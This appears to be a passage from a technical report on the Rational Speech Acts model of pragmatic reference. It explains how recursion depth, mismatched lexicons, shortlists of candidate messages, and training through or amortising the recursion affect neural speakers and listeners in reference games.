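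Unlike the total, utility can fall as the recursion gets deeper. The speaker's randomness does not depend on the listener, so a listener step can raise the total only by raising utility. But a speaker step can raise the total by increasing randomness even as utility falls. This happens in the balanced two-object game at α = 0.8, using natural logarithms.

| Pair | Randomness | Expected utility | Total | Accuracy |
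|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 with L0 | 0.656 | −0.658 | 0.129 | 0.545 |
| S1 with L1 | 0.656 | −0.656 | 0.131 | 0.537 |
| S2 with L1 | 0.669 | −0.671 | 0.133 | 0.530 |
| S2 with L2 | 0.669 | −0.669 | 0.134 | 0.524 |
| limit | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.139 | 0.500 |

The total rises and accuracy falls at every step. When L1 replaces L0, accuracy falls even though utility improves slightly. Utility is logarithmic, so it penalizes overconfidence, and L0 is more confident than S1's loose choice of words justifies. L1 is less confident, which improves utility, but a listener that guesses in proportion to its beliefs then picks the target less often.

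Zaslavsky and colleagues ran the same comparison on a graded version of the three-face lexicon. From the same L0, expected utility fell with depth at α = 0.9 and rose at α = 1.2. They also find that expected utility cannot fall if the zeros in the lexicon prevent the first speaker from being more random than it already is. They suspect that earlier simulations missed the fall in expected utility because the speakers in those simulations usually started out highly random.

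The change of direction comes at exactly α = 1 when priors are equal, messages are free, the lexicon has no zeros and there are as many messages as objects. With a listener that uses Bayes' rule, the total equals

(α − 1) · I + H(U) − α · H(M)

Here I is the information that messages carry about the target, H(U) is the variety of the speaker's messages across all games, and H(M) is the uncertainty about the target before any message. The last term is fixed. Variety is greatest when the speaker uses all messages equally often, as happens both when the speaker picks messages at random and when each object has its own message. The first term determines which of these two is better. Below α = 1, more information lowers the total, so the best arrangement is a speaker who picks at random and a listener who learns nothing. Above α = 1, the best arrangement is a one-to-one code.

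The recursion does not always find these best arrangements, because it can settle at a point that small changes cannot improve but larger ones could. When the lexicon contains zeros but still allows a one-to-one code, that code remains optimal from α = 1 upwards. Below 1, the zeros usually rule out the uninformative arrangement, so some information survives. Unequal costs can introduce further turning points. *Semantics-Native Communication with Contextual Reasoning* (2021) notes the link with Sinkhorn scaling at α = 1 and presents a simulation with 100 entities and 100 concepts in which its own version of the total settles when α is 1.1, 1.5 or 2.

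The variety term rewards the standard speaker for randomness in itself. Zaslavsky and colleagues remove it in a variant based on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much accuracy is possible with a limited number of bits. Their speaker minimises the information its messages carry minus α times the utility. The only change to the recursion is that the speaker also multiplies each message's weight by how often the previous round's speaker used that message overall. Unlike a message cost, this factor changes every round.

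At α = 1 the new factor cancels the listener's rescaling, so each speaker repeats the one before and depth has no effect, with or without zeros. The variant also differs from the standard rule when a word fits everything. If the three-face game includes "friend", a word true of every face, then at α = 0.5 the standard speaker spreads its choices almost evenly over all the available words, while the variant's speaker says only "friend". Both speakers convey little, but the variant's does so with less effort. The variant matches people's answers in the three-face game about as well as the standard rule does.

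A network can also maximise this total without the recursion, by using gradient descent to adjust its parameters in small steps. Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*, compared the two methods on Monroe and colleagues' colour game, reduced to the 100 most frequent messages. They trained a neural lexicon on single colours without their context. Its literal listener picked the target from people's messages 83.4% of the time. One round of recursion at α = 1.17, the best settings found in tuning, raised this to 87.3%. Nine steps of gradient descent for each game instead raised it to 87.4%.

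All the pragmatic speakers matched people's choice of words less often than the literal speaker did, and the recursive one matched them least often. For one patch that a person called "gray", it produced "blue", which set the patch further apart from the other two but is not what people would call it. Hu and colleagues suspect that recursion was exploiting small differences in a graded lexicon. A listener with the same lexicon may understand such a speaker perfectly even when a person does not.

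### When the agents' lexicons differ

Everything so far assumes that speaker and listener start from the same lexicon. Separately trained networks never do, and errors in an agent's model of its partner do measurable harm. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies how small differences between lexicons affect the end point of the recursion. It treats communication as optimal transport, the problem of moving mass from one arrangement to another with the least effort. Here the speaker moves probability from objects to messages. The penalty for using a message for an object grows as the listener becomes less likely to understand it, and a separate term rewards spreading probability widely. The larger the parameter λ, the less that reward counts and the more greedily the agents choose the best messages.

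The solution is to raise the lexicon to the power λ and then apply Sinkhorn scaling until it converges. The exponent λ therefore acts only once, while α acts in every round. In the balanced two-object game, λ = 2 raises the cross-ratio from 4 to 16, and the listener settles at 0.80. With α = 2, the listener continues toward certainty.

From this viewpoint, a typical RSA model, with its one or two rounds, stops before it reaches the optimum. Wang and colleagues give an example with four possible numbers of red apples. If "two" literally means "at least two", and the other number words work the same way, S1 and L1 communicate correctly half the time, while full recursion at λ = 1 communicates correctly every time. Full recursion at λ = 1 also helps when the speaker misjudges the listener's level. L0 and L1 have the same cross-ratios, so a speaker who plans to the limit reaches the same plan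 from either.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for finite λ, the limit varies continuously with the lexicon and the priors if it exists. Small enough disagreements therefore cause only small losses. They also simulated lexicons of 100 messages and 100 objects at λ = 1, changing 3% of the entries for one agent. Larger changes reduced accuracy more for a one-round approximation than for the full recursion. Across lexicons of 25 to 400 messages, full recursion was more likely to beat one round when the lexicon was larger.

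One of their own examples shows how much "small enough" can hide. The speaker has the correct lexicon for three messages and three objects:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Message 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Message 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only one complete pairing of messages with objects avoids the zeros, so the speaker settles on message 1 for object 1, message 2 for object 2 and message 3 for object 3. The listener's lexicon is identical except that message 3 has a value of 0.1 for object 1 instead of 0. This allows a second complete pairing, whose values multiply to 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, compared with 1 for the correct pairing. At λ = 1, the listener gives the right object a probability of only 0.41, which rises only to 0.76 if the error is reduced to 0.001. The guarantee of continuity holds, but the probability changes very steeply when the error is near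 zero.

Stopping the recursion early is safer in this game. With the accurate lexicon on both sides, S1 and L1 win 62% of games at α = 1, and the listener's 0.1 error lowers this to 54%. The same error lowers the fully recursive pair's win rate from 100% to 41%. Depth did protect the agents against errors in the averages over large random lexicons, so its effect depends on the lexicon. Depth is risky when a false entry completes a rival code.

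This gets worse as the agents become greedier (higher λ). In the same example, the listener's probability of the right object falls to 0.32 at λ = 2 and 0.25 at λ = 3, and approaches zero as λ increases further. (Wang and colleagues print 0.25 for λ = 2.) As λ grows, each agent puts all its weight on the pairing with the largest product in its own lexicon. If the agents' largest products belong to different pairings, their codes can have nothing in common. In simulations with 50 messages, 50 objects and λ between 0.1 and 40, the loss from mismatched lexicons grew with λ and was larger when the entries were initially close to equal. Agents that take the single best option after one round can also fail because two objects can have the same best message.

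When α is above 1, each round of reasoning strengthens an agent's initial preference, because it multiplies the logarithm of the cross-ratio by α. Suppose two messages fit two objects almost equally well. The speaker's lexicon rates message 1 as 2% better for object 1, and the listener's rates it as 2% better for object 2. At α = 1, they win half their games, however long they reason. At α = 2, with each agent reasoning from its own lexicon, they win 49% with S5 and L5, 14% with S8 and L8, and fewer than one game in a thousand with S10 and L10. If the two lexicons had agreed on the 2% preference, the same ten rounds would have let them win nearly every game.

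## Building the recursion on neural networks

The worked examples started from a small table and a short list of messages. Neither exists in advance when the objects are pictures and speakers can write any sentence. A network can compute the numbers that the table held, but replacing the list of messages is harder.

### Networks in place of the table

A neural listener scores objects against a message. Andreas and Klein represent a message by the words and short phrases it contains, and a scene by its objects and actions. A small network combines the two into one score per scene, and L0 turns the scores into probabilities as Naszádi and colleagues' listener does. Monroe and colleagues' listener reads the message one word at a time and outputs a region of colour space, defined by a centre and a shape. A patch scores higher the closer it lies to the centre. The region depends only on the words,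 so the other patches in view affect L0's answer only when the scores are turned into probabilities.

The neural speaker S0 generates a message word by word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the target and the words so far. The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its words. S0 can therefore both generate messages and compute the probability of a message someone else wrote.

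Because separately trained networks do not share a lexicon, each makes its own mistakes. Combining a speaker and a listener can correct some of these mistakes even if neither reasons about the other, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from pragmatics.

### The sum over all messages

L0 takes little compute because its probabilities only have to sum to 1 over the objects in view. S1 takes far more because its probabilities have to sum to 1 over every message it could send. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 3 × 10²¹ strings of exactly five words, and L0 would have to score all of them.

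A listener that reasons about S1 needs this sum. In the opening example, L0 gives the red circle and the red square the same probability, 0.5, on hearing "red". L1 prefers the circle only because S1's totals differ. At α = 1, the weights add up to 1 for the red circle (0.5 for "red" and 0.5 for "circle") and 1.5 for the red square (0.5 for "red" and 1 for "square"). So S1 says "red" half the time for the circle and a third of the time for the square.

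A speaker that only needs its best message can skip the division, because the total is the same for every message. It still has to find that message, and with Andreas and Klein's listener it cannot build the best sentence word by word, because the listener's score for a sentence does not split into separate contributions from each word.

Restricting the recursion to a shortlist of messages solves the problem. L0 fills in a table with the shortlisted messages as rows and the objects as columns, and the recursion runs as before. Further rounds only rescale this table, without running the networks again, so S2 and L2 need almost no extra computation once S1 is available.

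But a listener can only consider alternatives on the list. If "square" is missing from the list in the opening example, "red" becomes the only word for the red square. L1 then gives the square a probability of two thirds on hearing "red", which reverses the correct inference. In their survey, Fried, Tomlin and colleagues count the fixed set of candidate messages among the main limitations of RSA.

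### The sampling speaker

Andreas and Klein (2016) take the shortlist from S0. To describe a target picture *m*, their S1 follows three steps:

1. S0 generates a number of captions for the target.
2. L0 reads each caption *u* alongside both pictures, and S1 gives the caption the score S0(u|m)^λ · L0(m|u)^(1−λ).
3. S1 sends the caption with the highest score.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, weighs fluency against informativeness. At λ = 1, S1 sends the caption that is most probable under S0. At λ = 0, it sends the one that L0 is most likely to interpret correctly. Andreas and Klein chose 0.02, so S1 prefers a caption that is 1,000 times less probable under S0 than another if L0's probability for the target is more than about 1.15 times as high. This is equivalent to the speaker rule with an infinite α and a message cost of about 0.02 times the negative logarithm of S0's probability.

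Andreas and Klein tested the speaker on a set of 10,020 clip-art scenes with up to six captions each. People played the listener and chose between two scenes. Accuracy on the development scenes, used for tuning, rose with the number of captions.

| Captions sampled | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 75% | 83% | 85% |

With one caption there are no alternatives to choose from, so 66% is the literal speaker's score. Going from 100 to 1,000 captions takes ten times as much computation and adds only two points, so they used 100.

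On new scenes, S1 reached 81%, compared with 64% for the literal speaker and 69% for an earlier method that trains a captioning network to favour contrastive captions. When the two scenes differed in exactly one object, the figures were 68%, 53% and 58%. Andreas and Klein also built a speaker by hand that received only the objects missing from the other scene. It scored 78% on the development scenes, compared with 83% for S1, which had to find the differences through L0's responses.

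They also tried to remove the search by training a single network, with both pictures as input, to imitate the captions that S1 had chosen. It scored 69% on the development scenes, not significantly better than the literal speaker's 66%. They suggest that a shallow network may be unable to approximate the reasoning, or that random pairs of training scenes were too easy to tell apart for the network to learn pragmatic behaviour.

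Researchers still use candidate sampling. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), a language model serves as both S0 and L0, and S1 chooses among 32 candidate clues.

### Strings that work on only one listener

The fluency term is needed even though S0 has already written all the candidates. L0 learned only from real captions, so its training doesn't determine how it responds to garbled ones. Some garbled strings will happen to lead L0 to the right answer, and a speaker that maximises L0's probability of that answer will favour them. Andreas and Klein compare these strings to the inputs that fool image classifiers.

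To choose λ, they collected human ratings of accuracy and fluency for 1,000 sampled captions and worked out which captions each value would have selected. Ignoring S0 (λ = 0) gave the highest accuracy but less fluent captions. At λ = 0.02, fluency rose to 4.8 out of 5, matching the literal speaker, with little loss of accuracy. Larger values made the captions more generic. For one pair of scenes, the caption changed from "a hamburger on the ground" at λ = 0 to "the airplane is in the sky" at λ = 0.2.

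The effect is much larger when the search goes beyond S0's own captions. Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023), in *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, tested captions for sets of ten similar photographs on a neural listener and on people. One of their methods builds a caption from words that are probable for the target and improbable for the other photographs. When they tuned it to maximise the neural listener's accuracy, that listener found the target 77.5% of the time and people found it 54.0% of the time. When they tuned it to write more natural text, the neural listener's accuracy fell to 73.2% and people's rose to 63.7%. The human figures come from 100 sets of photographs with three judges each, so small differences mean little, but people's accuracy rose by about ten points.

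Accuracy with a neural listener can therefore overstate how well a speaker communicates. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues recommend testing with a listener as different as possible from the one inside the speaker, and with people when possible. A network trained on separate data is a weaker safeguard than human listeners, because it may share some quirks with the speaker's internal listener.

### The colour corpus

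Andreas and Klein's system stops at S1. Monroe and colleagues (2017) added the next step, a listener that interprets messages from people. They needed messages written for a partner, so they paired people online to play 50 rounds of the colour game using a chat box. After filtering, the corpus has 948 games, 46,994 rounds and 53,365 speaker messages.

The rounds divide almost equally into "far", "close" and "split" rounds. In split rounds, only one of the other colours resembles the target. Human accuracy was 97% in far rounds, 90% in split rounds and 83% in close rounds.

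Speakers adapted their wording to the context. Comparatives such as "the darker blue" appeared in 14% of messages in split rounds, where the speaker often has to distinguish the target from a single rival, and in 2% of messages in far rounds. Superlatives such as "the bluest one" were most common in close rounds, at 17%. The trained S0 reproduced part of this pattern. S1, which chooses among S0's messages according to L0, did not differ qualitatively from S0 on any measure of wording, probably because S0 had already learned from pragmatic speakers.

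The corpus remains in use. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) trains neural agents on a processed version of it.

### Two chains and their blend

Monroe and colleagues built listeners from both starting points. The listener-based chain runs from L0 to S1 to L1. S1's shortlist has 25 messages: eight that S0 generates for each of the three colours, plus the one the listener received. Repeated messages stay on the list, so the ones S0 produces often count for more. Removing the repeats made the listener somewhat worse. Because the shortlist is random, the listener runs the whole procedure eight times and averages the results.

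The speaker-based chain stops at its first listener, which applies Bayes' rule to S0. It needs no shortlist, because S0 generates messages word by word and its probabilities already sum to 1.

A blend raises the probabilities from two listeners to the power of their weights, multiplies them, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table gives the accuracy of every variant. Perplexity measures how little probability a listener gives to the right colour, so lower is better and 1 is perfect.

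| Listener | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| **Development rounds** | | |
| L0 | 83.30% | 1.73 |
| Speaker-based listener | 80.51% | 1.59 |
| L1 | 83.95% | 1.51 |
| L0 with speaker-based listener | 84.72% | 1.47 |
| L0 with L1 | 83.98% | 1.50 |
| All three | 84.84% | 1.45 |
| People | 90.40% | |
| **Test rounds** | | |
| L0 | 85.08% | 1.62 |
| All three | 86.98% | 1.39 |
| People | 91.08% | |

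On the development rounds, the full system gains 1.54 points over L0. Going from L0 to L1 gains a statistically significant 0.65 points. Blending L0 with the speaker-based listener gains 1.42 points, although that listener is the least accurate on its own. Adding L1 to this blend gains only 0.12 points more, which is not significant. The recursion accounts for 8% to 42% of the total gain, depending on whether it is added last or first, and the rest comes from combining two separately trained networks.

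The recursion helps more when measured by perplexity. L1 alone lowers perplexity from 1.73 to 1.51, most of the way to the full system's 1.45. L0 is often confident and wrong, and L1 moves some of its probability to the right colour, though not always enough to make it the first choice. But the blend without L1 already reaches 1.47, so on this measure too the recursion adds little once S0 is included.

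In one round from the corpus, L1 corrects a mistake by L0. The three patches are an ordinary blue, a bright cyan and a purplish brown, and the speaker says "blue" for the first. L0 gives the cyan a probability of 91%. S0's candidates for the ordinary blue include "true blue" and "light blue", but L0 also assigns both to the cyan. A speaker who meant the ordinary blue would thus have few good options, while one who meant the cyan would have many, so L1 gives the ordinary blue a probability of 68%. The same reasoning causes errors when the colour that is hard to describe is not the target, because L1 still favours it. Monroe and colleagues think this explains why the gain from L0 to L1 is small.

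In another round, the speaker says "drab green not the bluer one" for a greyish green shown beside a bluer green and a yellowish green. L0 gives the yellowish green a probability of over 99% because, out of context, it is a good example of a drab green that isn't blue. L1 still gives it 95%, since it relies on L0's reading of every message. S0 receives all three colours as input and has learned that "drab" suits the greyish one better in this context, so the speaker-based listener gives the target 94%. The full blend also chooses the target, giving it 63%. Part of the gain from blending therefore comes from S0's access to the context, which L0 lacks.

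The best tuned α for the full system was 0.544. When α is below 1, each further round of recursion brings the cross-ratios closer to 1, so an L2 built in the same way would probably draw weaker distinctions than L1. The best weight for L0 in its blend with L1 was −0.15. A negative weight pushes the answer further from L0 than L1 already is, and Monroe and colleagues take it to mean that L1 was "not quite pragmatic enough". More rounds of recursion at this α do not provide the stronger step away from L0 that a more pragmatic listener would need.

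### Reasoning or a second opinion

Averaging several networks usually improves accuracy, whatever the networks do. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) tested whether pairing a speaker with a listener gives a larger gain. Their listener follows instructions for tasks such as walking a route through virtual hallways or mixing the contents of coloured beakers. There are too many possible action sequences to list, so this listener also needs a shortlist. L0 proposes 40 sequences, and S0 scores each one by how probable it makes the instruction. In this report's numbering, the result is a speaker-based listener blended with L0, not an L1.

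With the total held at 20 networks, ten listeners and ten speakers together beat 20 listeners in all four tasks, by 3.1, 1.9, 0.8 and 0.5 points. Adding networks trained in the opposite direction therefore helps more than adding networks of the same kind, but the advantage is modest for listeners.

The gain is large for speakers. With ten networks in total, pairing speakers with listeners instead of using speakers alone raised the share of instructions that people followed correctly from 62% to 73% in the hallways and from 31% to 75% with the beakers. The difference from listeners makes sense because S0's training doesn't directly reward it for being understood, whereas L0's training already rewards finding the right answer.

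For objects in photographs, *A Joint Speaker-Listener-Reinforcer Model for Referring Expressions* (2016) also got its best interpretation results by combining a speaker with a listener.

### One word or one letter at a time

A speaker can avoid the shortlist by reasoning at every step of writing. *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference* (Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts, 2018) does this one character at a time. The speaker chooses among about 30 characters instead of about 20,000 words, so it can normalise over all its options exactly.

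At each step, S0 gives every next character a probability for each picture in view. Bayes' rule turns these into a listener's probabilities for the pictures. The speaker weights each character by its S0 probability given the target, times the listener's probability of the target raised to the power α. After the speaker adds a character, the listener's updated beliefs become its prior for the next one. Once the listener is almost sure of the target, all characters are about equally informative, and S0 alone determines the rest of the caption. The system has no separate L0 network, so it belongs to the speaker-first chain.

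Cohn-Gordon and colleagues tested it on sets of ten similar pictures, with a neural listener trained on a different half of the data. The character-based speaker improved from 48.9% without reasoning to 68.0% with it, while a version that reasons word by word improved from 57.6% to 60.6%. The two versions searched differently, so this does not show that characters are better units. The character version kept ten partial captions at once, while the word version committed to the best word at each step. When the character version also committed to the best character at each step, it reached 61.2%, about the same as the word version.

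The stronger evidence is that in 66% of the cases where the reasoning speaker succeeded and the literal one failed, the successful caption was not among the literal speaker's 50 best, so a speaker choosing from those 50 could not have found it.

A drawback of step-by-step reasoning is that it produces a different speaker from reasoning about whole messages. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018) show this in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* with a red dress, a blue dress and a red hat. The target is the red dress, and the possible messages are "dress", "red dress" and "red object". At α = 1, a speaker that compares whole messages says "red dress" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A word-by-word speaker starts with "red" 57% of the time, but then has to choose between "dress" and "object", so it says "red dress" only 38% of the time. Its most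 common message is the ambiguous "dress", at 43%. With a literal listener, the whole-message speaker succeeds in 75% of games and the word-by-word speaker in 69%.

They prove only a weak guarantee: if a speaker takes the best word at each step, the literal listener's probability for the target will be no worse than chance. The method also doesn't automatically reduce computation. If the lexicon covers only complete messages, scoring an unfinished one means considering every way of completing it. Saving computation depends on having a network such as S0, which scores unfinished messages directly.

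A speaker that chooses one word at a time matches some human habits better than one that compares whole messages. With a red dress and a blue hat in view, "dress" is enough, yet English speakers often say "red dress". With a penalty of 1 per word, the whole-message speaker produces "red dress" 27% of the time. The word-by-word speaker produces it half the time, because "red" and "dress" are equally good first words and "red" needs a noun after it. In Spanish the noun comes first, so the word-by-word speaker can stop after *vestido*, and both models produce the longer phrase 27% of the time. People also add unnecessary colour words less often in Spanish than in English.

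The quality of the text also suffers. In *Decoding, Fast and Slow*, Zarrieß, Buschmeier and colleagues (2021) repeated the character-level experiment with sets of three pictures and a large α of 5. The neural listener's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 70.4%, but the captions' score on a standard measure of similarity to human captions fell from 0.778 to 0.481. Captions repeated words more often, and the speaker produced 72 words that never occur in the training data, such as "hornes" for horses. Reasoning only at the first letter of each word kept most of the accuracy gain, at 66.9%, and harmed the text less, with a similarity of 0.606 and eight unknown words.

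Fried, Ou and Krojer combined the two approaches. At each step, their captioning network proposes up to 256 continuations, and a separate listener based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, scores the unfinished captions. A neural test listener found the target 77.3% of the time, compared with 65.4% when the CLIP listener only chose among finished captions. People found it 65.7% of the time, compared with 48.7% using the literal speaker's captions, 50.7% using those of a step-by-step RSA speaker with no separate listener, and 81.7% using captions written by people.

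More recent work also uses the listener's progress through a message, but during training. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), a listener network estimates where a person would look while taking in a description, and the speaker learns from those estimates. This speaker's descriptions became much more pragmatic than those of a speaker trained only on whether the listener picked the right object.

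## Training networks with the recursion inside

Monroe and colleagues trained their networks first and added the reasoning afterwards, so L1 used the lexicon L0 had already learned. The alternative is to run the recursion during training and adjust the network until L1 gives the right answers. The two methods learn different lexicons from the same games, because the people who wrote the messages were already reasoning about their listeners.

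### What a literal learner gets wrong

Suppose a literal learner watches many rounds of the three-face game, played by an S1 speaker with α = 1, and adjusts L0 to predict the target from the message. The speaker says "glasses" more often for GM than for HG, because HG also has the word "hat". The learner therefore ends up giving GM 0.60 and HG 0.40 on hearing "glasses". These are L1's probabilities, so the learner predicts well, but it has stored the speaker's preference for "hat" as part of the meaning of "glasses".

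The mistake matters when the scene changes. If a face with only a hat replaces M, "hat" becomes ambiguous and "mustache" fits only GM, so a listener who hears "glasses" should give HG a probability of 0.60. The literal learner still gives it 0.40. One round of recursion at test time raises this to 0.54, if "hat" fits both hatted faces equally well. In the original scene, however, the same round lowers the probability of HG from 0.40 to 0.31, because the learner then counts the speaker's reasoning twice.

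A learner that trains through L1 avoids both errors. If its lexicon already marks which words are false of which faces, L1 can reproduce the speaker's habits only if "glasses" fits HG and GM equally well. With that lexicon, the learner gives the right answer in the second scene too. In simulations by Naszádi and colleagues, learners without a model of the speaker's reasoning also did poorly with a pragmatic speaker's messages.

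McDowell and Goodman (2019), in *Learning from omission*, add that learners can use what a speaker leaves unsaid. Suppose a speaker describes one of three colour patches as "dark blue" rather than just "blue" or "dark". A literal learner concludes that "dark blue" fits this patch better than the other two. A pragmatic learner who knows that "blue" and "dark" also fit the patch can conclude that each of them fits another patch too, or the speaker would have used it. This inference works only if the learner already knows some shorter alternatives. McDowell and Goodman expected pragmatic learning to help more with complicated objects, because their long descriptions leave many shorter ones unused.

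### From the loss back to the weights

For an L1 listener, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that L1 gives the true target. The network scores the messages on a shortlist against the objects in view, and L0, S1 and L1 follow from the scores as before. The recursion uses only multiplication, division and powers, so the chain rule carries the error back from L1 through S1 and L0 to the scores, and from there to the network's weights. With equal priors and α = 1, and leaving out constants, the quantity to maximise is

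log L1(m|u) = log lexicon(m,u) − log Z₀(u) − log Z₁(m) − log Z₂(u)

where Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂ are the totals by which L0, S1 and L1 divide to make their probabilities sum to 1. A literal learner has only the first two terms, which raise the message's fit to the target and lower its fit to the other objects. The Z₁ term is where omission teaches something. It shrinks when the unsent messages become worse at picking out the target, which happens when they fit the other objects better. The Z₂ term lowers the probability that S1 would have sent the same message for another object.

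The difference already appears in a single game with three messages and three objects, where the network scores every message-object pair equally and each lexicon entry is *e* to the power of the score. The table gives the direction and relative size of the first update at α = 1.

| Score | Literal training | Training through L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent message, target | +0.67 | +0.44 |
| Sent message, each other object | −0.33 | −0.22 |
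| Each unsent message, target | 0 | −0.22 |
| Each unsent message, each other object | 0 | +0.11 |

Monroe and Potts (2015) derive a gradient rule that applies to agents at every level of recursion. An agent's gradient is the gradient of the agent one level down for the choice made, minus the average of that gradient over all available choices, weighted by the probability the current agent assigns to each. The rule is applied repeatedly until it reaches the lowest-level agent, so each added level of reasoning adds a layer to differentiate. They compare the agents to the hidden layers of a neural network, except that the function each layer computes depends on which objects and messages are available.

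### What training through the recursion gains

Monroe and Potts tested this on the TUNA corpus, in which participants described one piece of furniture or one person among eight candidates. They used the speaker-first chain, up to the first speaker above S0. S0 was a simple classifier whose weights linked properties of the target to properties in the message. Across 780 trials, the models had to predict exactly which properties the participant mentioned.

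The same chain with a true-or-false lexicon and no training matched the human description in 2.2% of trials. The trained S0 reached 23.3%, and the speaker trained through the recursion reached 25.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning people's habits, such as naming an object's colour or type when this distinguishes nothing. The recursion raised accuracy on the pictures of people from 17.8% to 22.5%, but not on furniture, where accuracy went from 28.1% to 27.6%. S0 mentioned beards and hair too rarely even when they were highly informative, and training through the recursion corrected this. The test measures resemblance to human descriptions, not how often a listener would have found the target.

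McDowell and Goodman tested listeners that use a neural lexicon, a network that reads a message and an object and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how well they fit. A second network, trained beforehand to describe single objects, supplies ten messages for each of the three objects, and the shortlist consists of these plus the message received. They redrew the shortlist for each batch of training games and used α = 8.

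They used Monroe and colleagues' colour corpus and a new corpus of 10,666 rounds in which each object is a three-by-three grid of colours. The table shows accuracy on test rounds.

| Agent used in training | Agent used in testing | Colours | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | L0 | 86.56% | 54.43% |
| L0 | L1 | 86.71% | 54.55% |
| L1 | L1 | 87.71% | 62.00% |

Adding L1 to an already trained lexicon barely improved accuracy on either task. Training through L1 added another 1.0 points on colours and 7.5 on grids, so the benefit came from the different lexicon that this training produced. On colours, the result also beat the 86.98% of Monroe and colleagues' three-way blend. The larger gain on grids fits the prediction about complicated objects, although 62% is still far below the 93% that people achieved.

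The advantage of pragmatic training on colours grew as McDowell and Goodman reduced the number of training games. On grids, it stayed large at most training set sizes but disappeared for the hardest rounds with the least data. They conclude that omission helps most with an intermediate amount of data, because a learner with too little does not know the alternatives and one with enough can learn the meanings directly.

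The lexicon trained through L1 was also looser, with words such as "greenish" applying to wider regions of colour space. This is expected from the three-face example, since S1 can narrow a loose meaning in context. With only 250 training examples, the L0-trained meanings fitted odd patches of colour space, while the L1-trained ones were smoother. Part of the gain may therefore come from the recursion preventing the network from memorising its data, as McDowell and Goodman suggest.

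Researchers still train this way. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which models figurative language, fits a small network by comparing L1's output with the correct meanings.

### Learning the result in one pass

Even with a trained lexicon, S1 has to compare a shortlist of messages in every game. Amortisation moves this work into training, where a network learns to produce the message that the recursion would have chosen. At test time, the network produces the message without comparing candidates.

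White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, trained such a speaker with a fixed listener, L0. The speaker receives all the images and writes a message. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that L0 gives the target, plus a small penalty for length. This loss omits S1's division over all possible messages, so the speaker doesn't have to consider alternatives. Because words are discrete, the training uses a standard approximation that lets the gradient pass from L0 through the chosen words to the speaker, which learns from it how each word affected L0's answer.

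The loss also lacks the reward for randomness that keeps an ordinary S1 from always sending its best message, so the ideal result of this training is S1 with an infinite α.

White and colleagues used two sets of games, with three images in each game. One set had 76,000 games with coloured shapes and a vocabulary of 15 words. The other was Monroe and colleagues' colour corpus. They trained the evaluation listeners on data that the speakers had not seen. On colours, S0 scored 67% and the amortised speaker scored 94%, the highest of all, including the messages people had written. On shapes, S0 scored 73%. The amortised speaker did about as well as a speaker that chose explicitly among five candidates, and only slightly worse than one that compared every possible message. It also came closest to the speaker that compared every message when the target had a colour or shape missing from training.

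The amortised speaker wrote messages about as fast as S0, since both need a single pass. The explicit speakers took much longer because they ran the listener on every candidate. White and colleagues note that a better implementation could narrow the gap.

This speaker scored high on colours, but its messages were the least like human English of any speaker's, and White and colleagues did not test whether people could understand them. The messages worked with listeners trained on other data, so they are not a code that works only with the speaker's own L0. That does not show that people would understand them.

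White and colleagues used the listener's gradient directly, whereas Andreas and Klein's unsuccessful one-pass network imitated S1's captions. Imitating S1 did work in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023), which treated a programming task as a reference game. The objects are regular expressions (patterns that match certain strings), and each message is a string marked as matching or not. In each training round, a speaker network proposes examples, a listener network proposes competing patterns, and S1 picks the most informative example. Both networks then train on the chosen examples. When people supplied up to ten examples, the resulting listener found the right pattern 66% of the time, compared with 43% for the literal listener and 59% for a listener trained further on human-written examples.

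White and colleagues also trained a speaker on success or failure alone, without access to L0's probabilities. It did no better than S0 on shapes and learned nothing useful on colours. Larger pretrained models have since overcome this limit. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, training a vision-language model only on whether a listener network found the object raised people's accuracy from 75.2% to 86.0%, but lengthened the model's descriptions from 15.4 words to 18.1. One speaker trained on estimated gaze reached 80.0% with 9.5 words, and another reached 75.5% with 4.0. Descriptions given by people reached 92.5% with 3.4 words.

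Without a penalty for length, a speaker can add words to avoid being misunderstood. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, compared training for success, for brevity and for both in games where the same photographs come up repeatedly. They trained one speaker to prefer the shortest description that succeeded with a simulated listener. Over a game with people, its messages became 41% shorter while people's accuracy rose. The messages of a speaker trained only for success became 7% longer, and a speaker trained only for brevity was often misunderstood.

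### Networks that train each other

The amortised speaker needs a listener to learn from, and that listener is literal. Vogel and colleagues (2014) found a way to build higher levels, by letting speaker and listener generate training data for each other:

1. The literal speaker S0 picks a random true message for every target in a set of games.
2. A listener network learns to recover the target from the game and the message.
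3. A speaker network learns to send, for each target, a message that this listener interprets correctly.
4. The new speaker replaces S0, and the procedure repeats.

Each repetition adds a round to the speaker-first chain. At test time, the listener network chooses a face without recursion, using a single hidden layer. It receives twelve yes-or-no inputs, nine for which face has which feature and three for the message.

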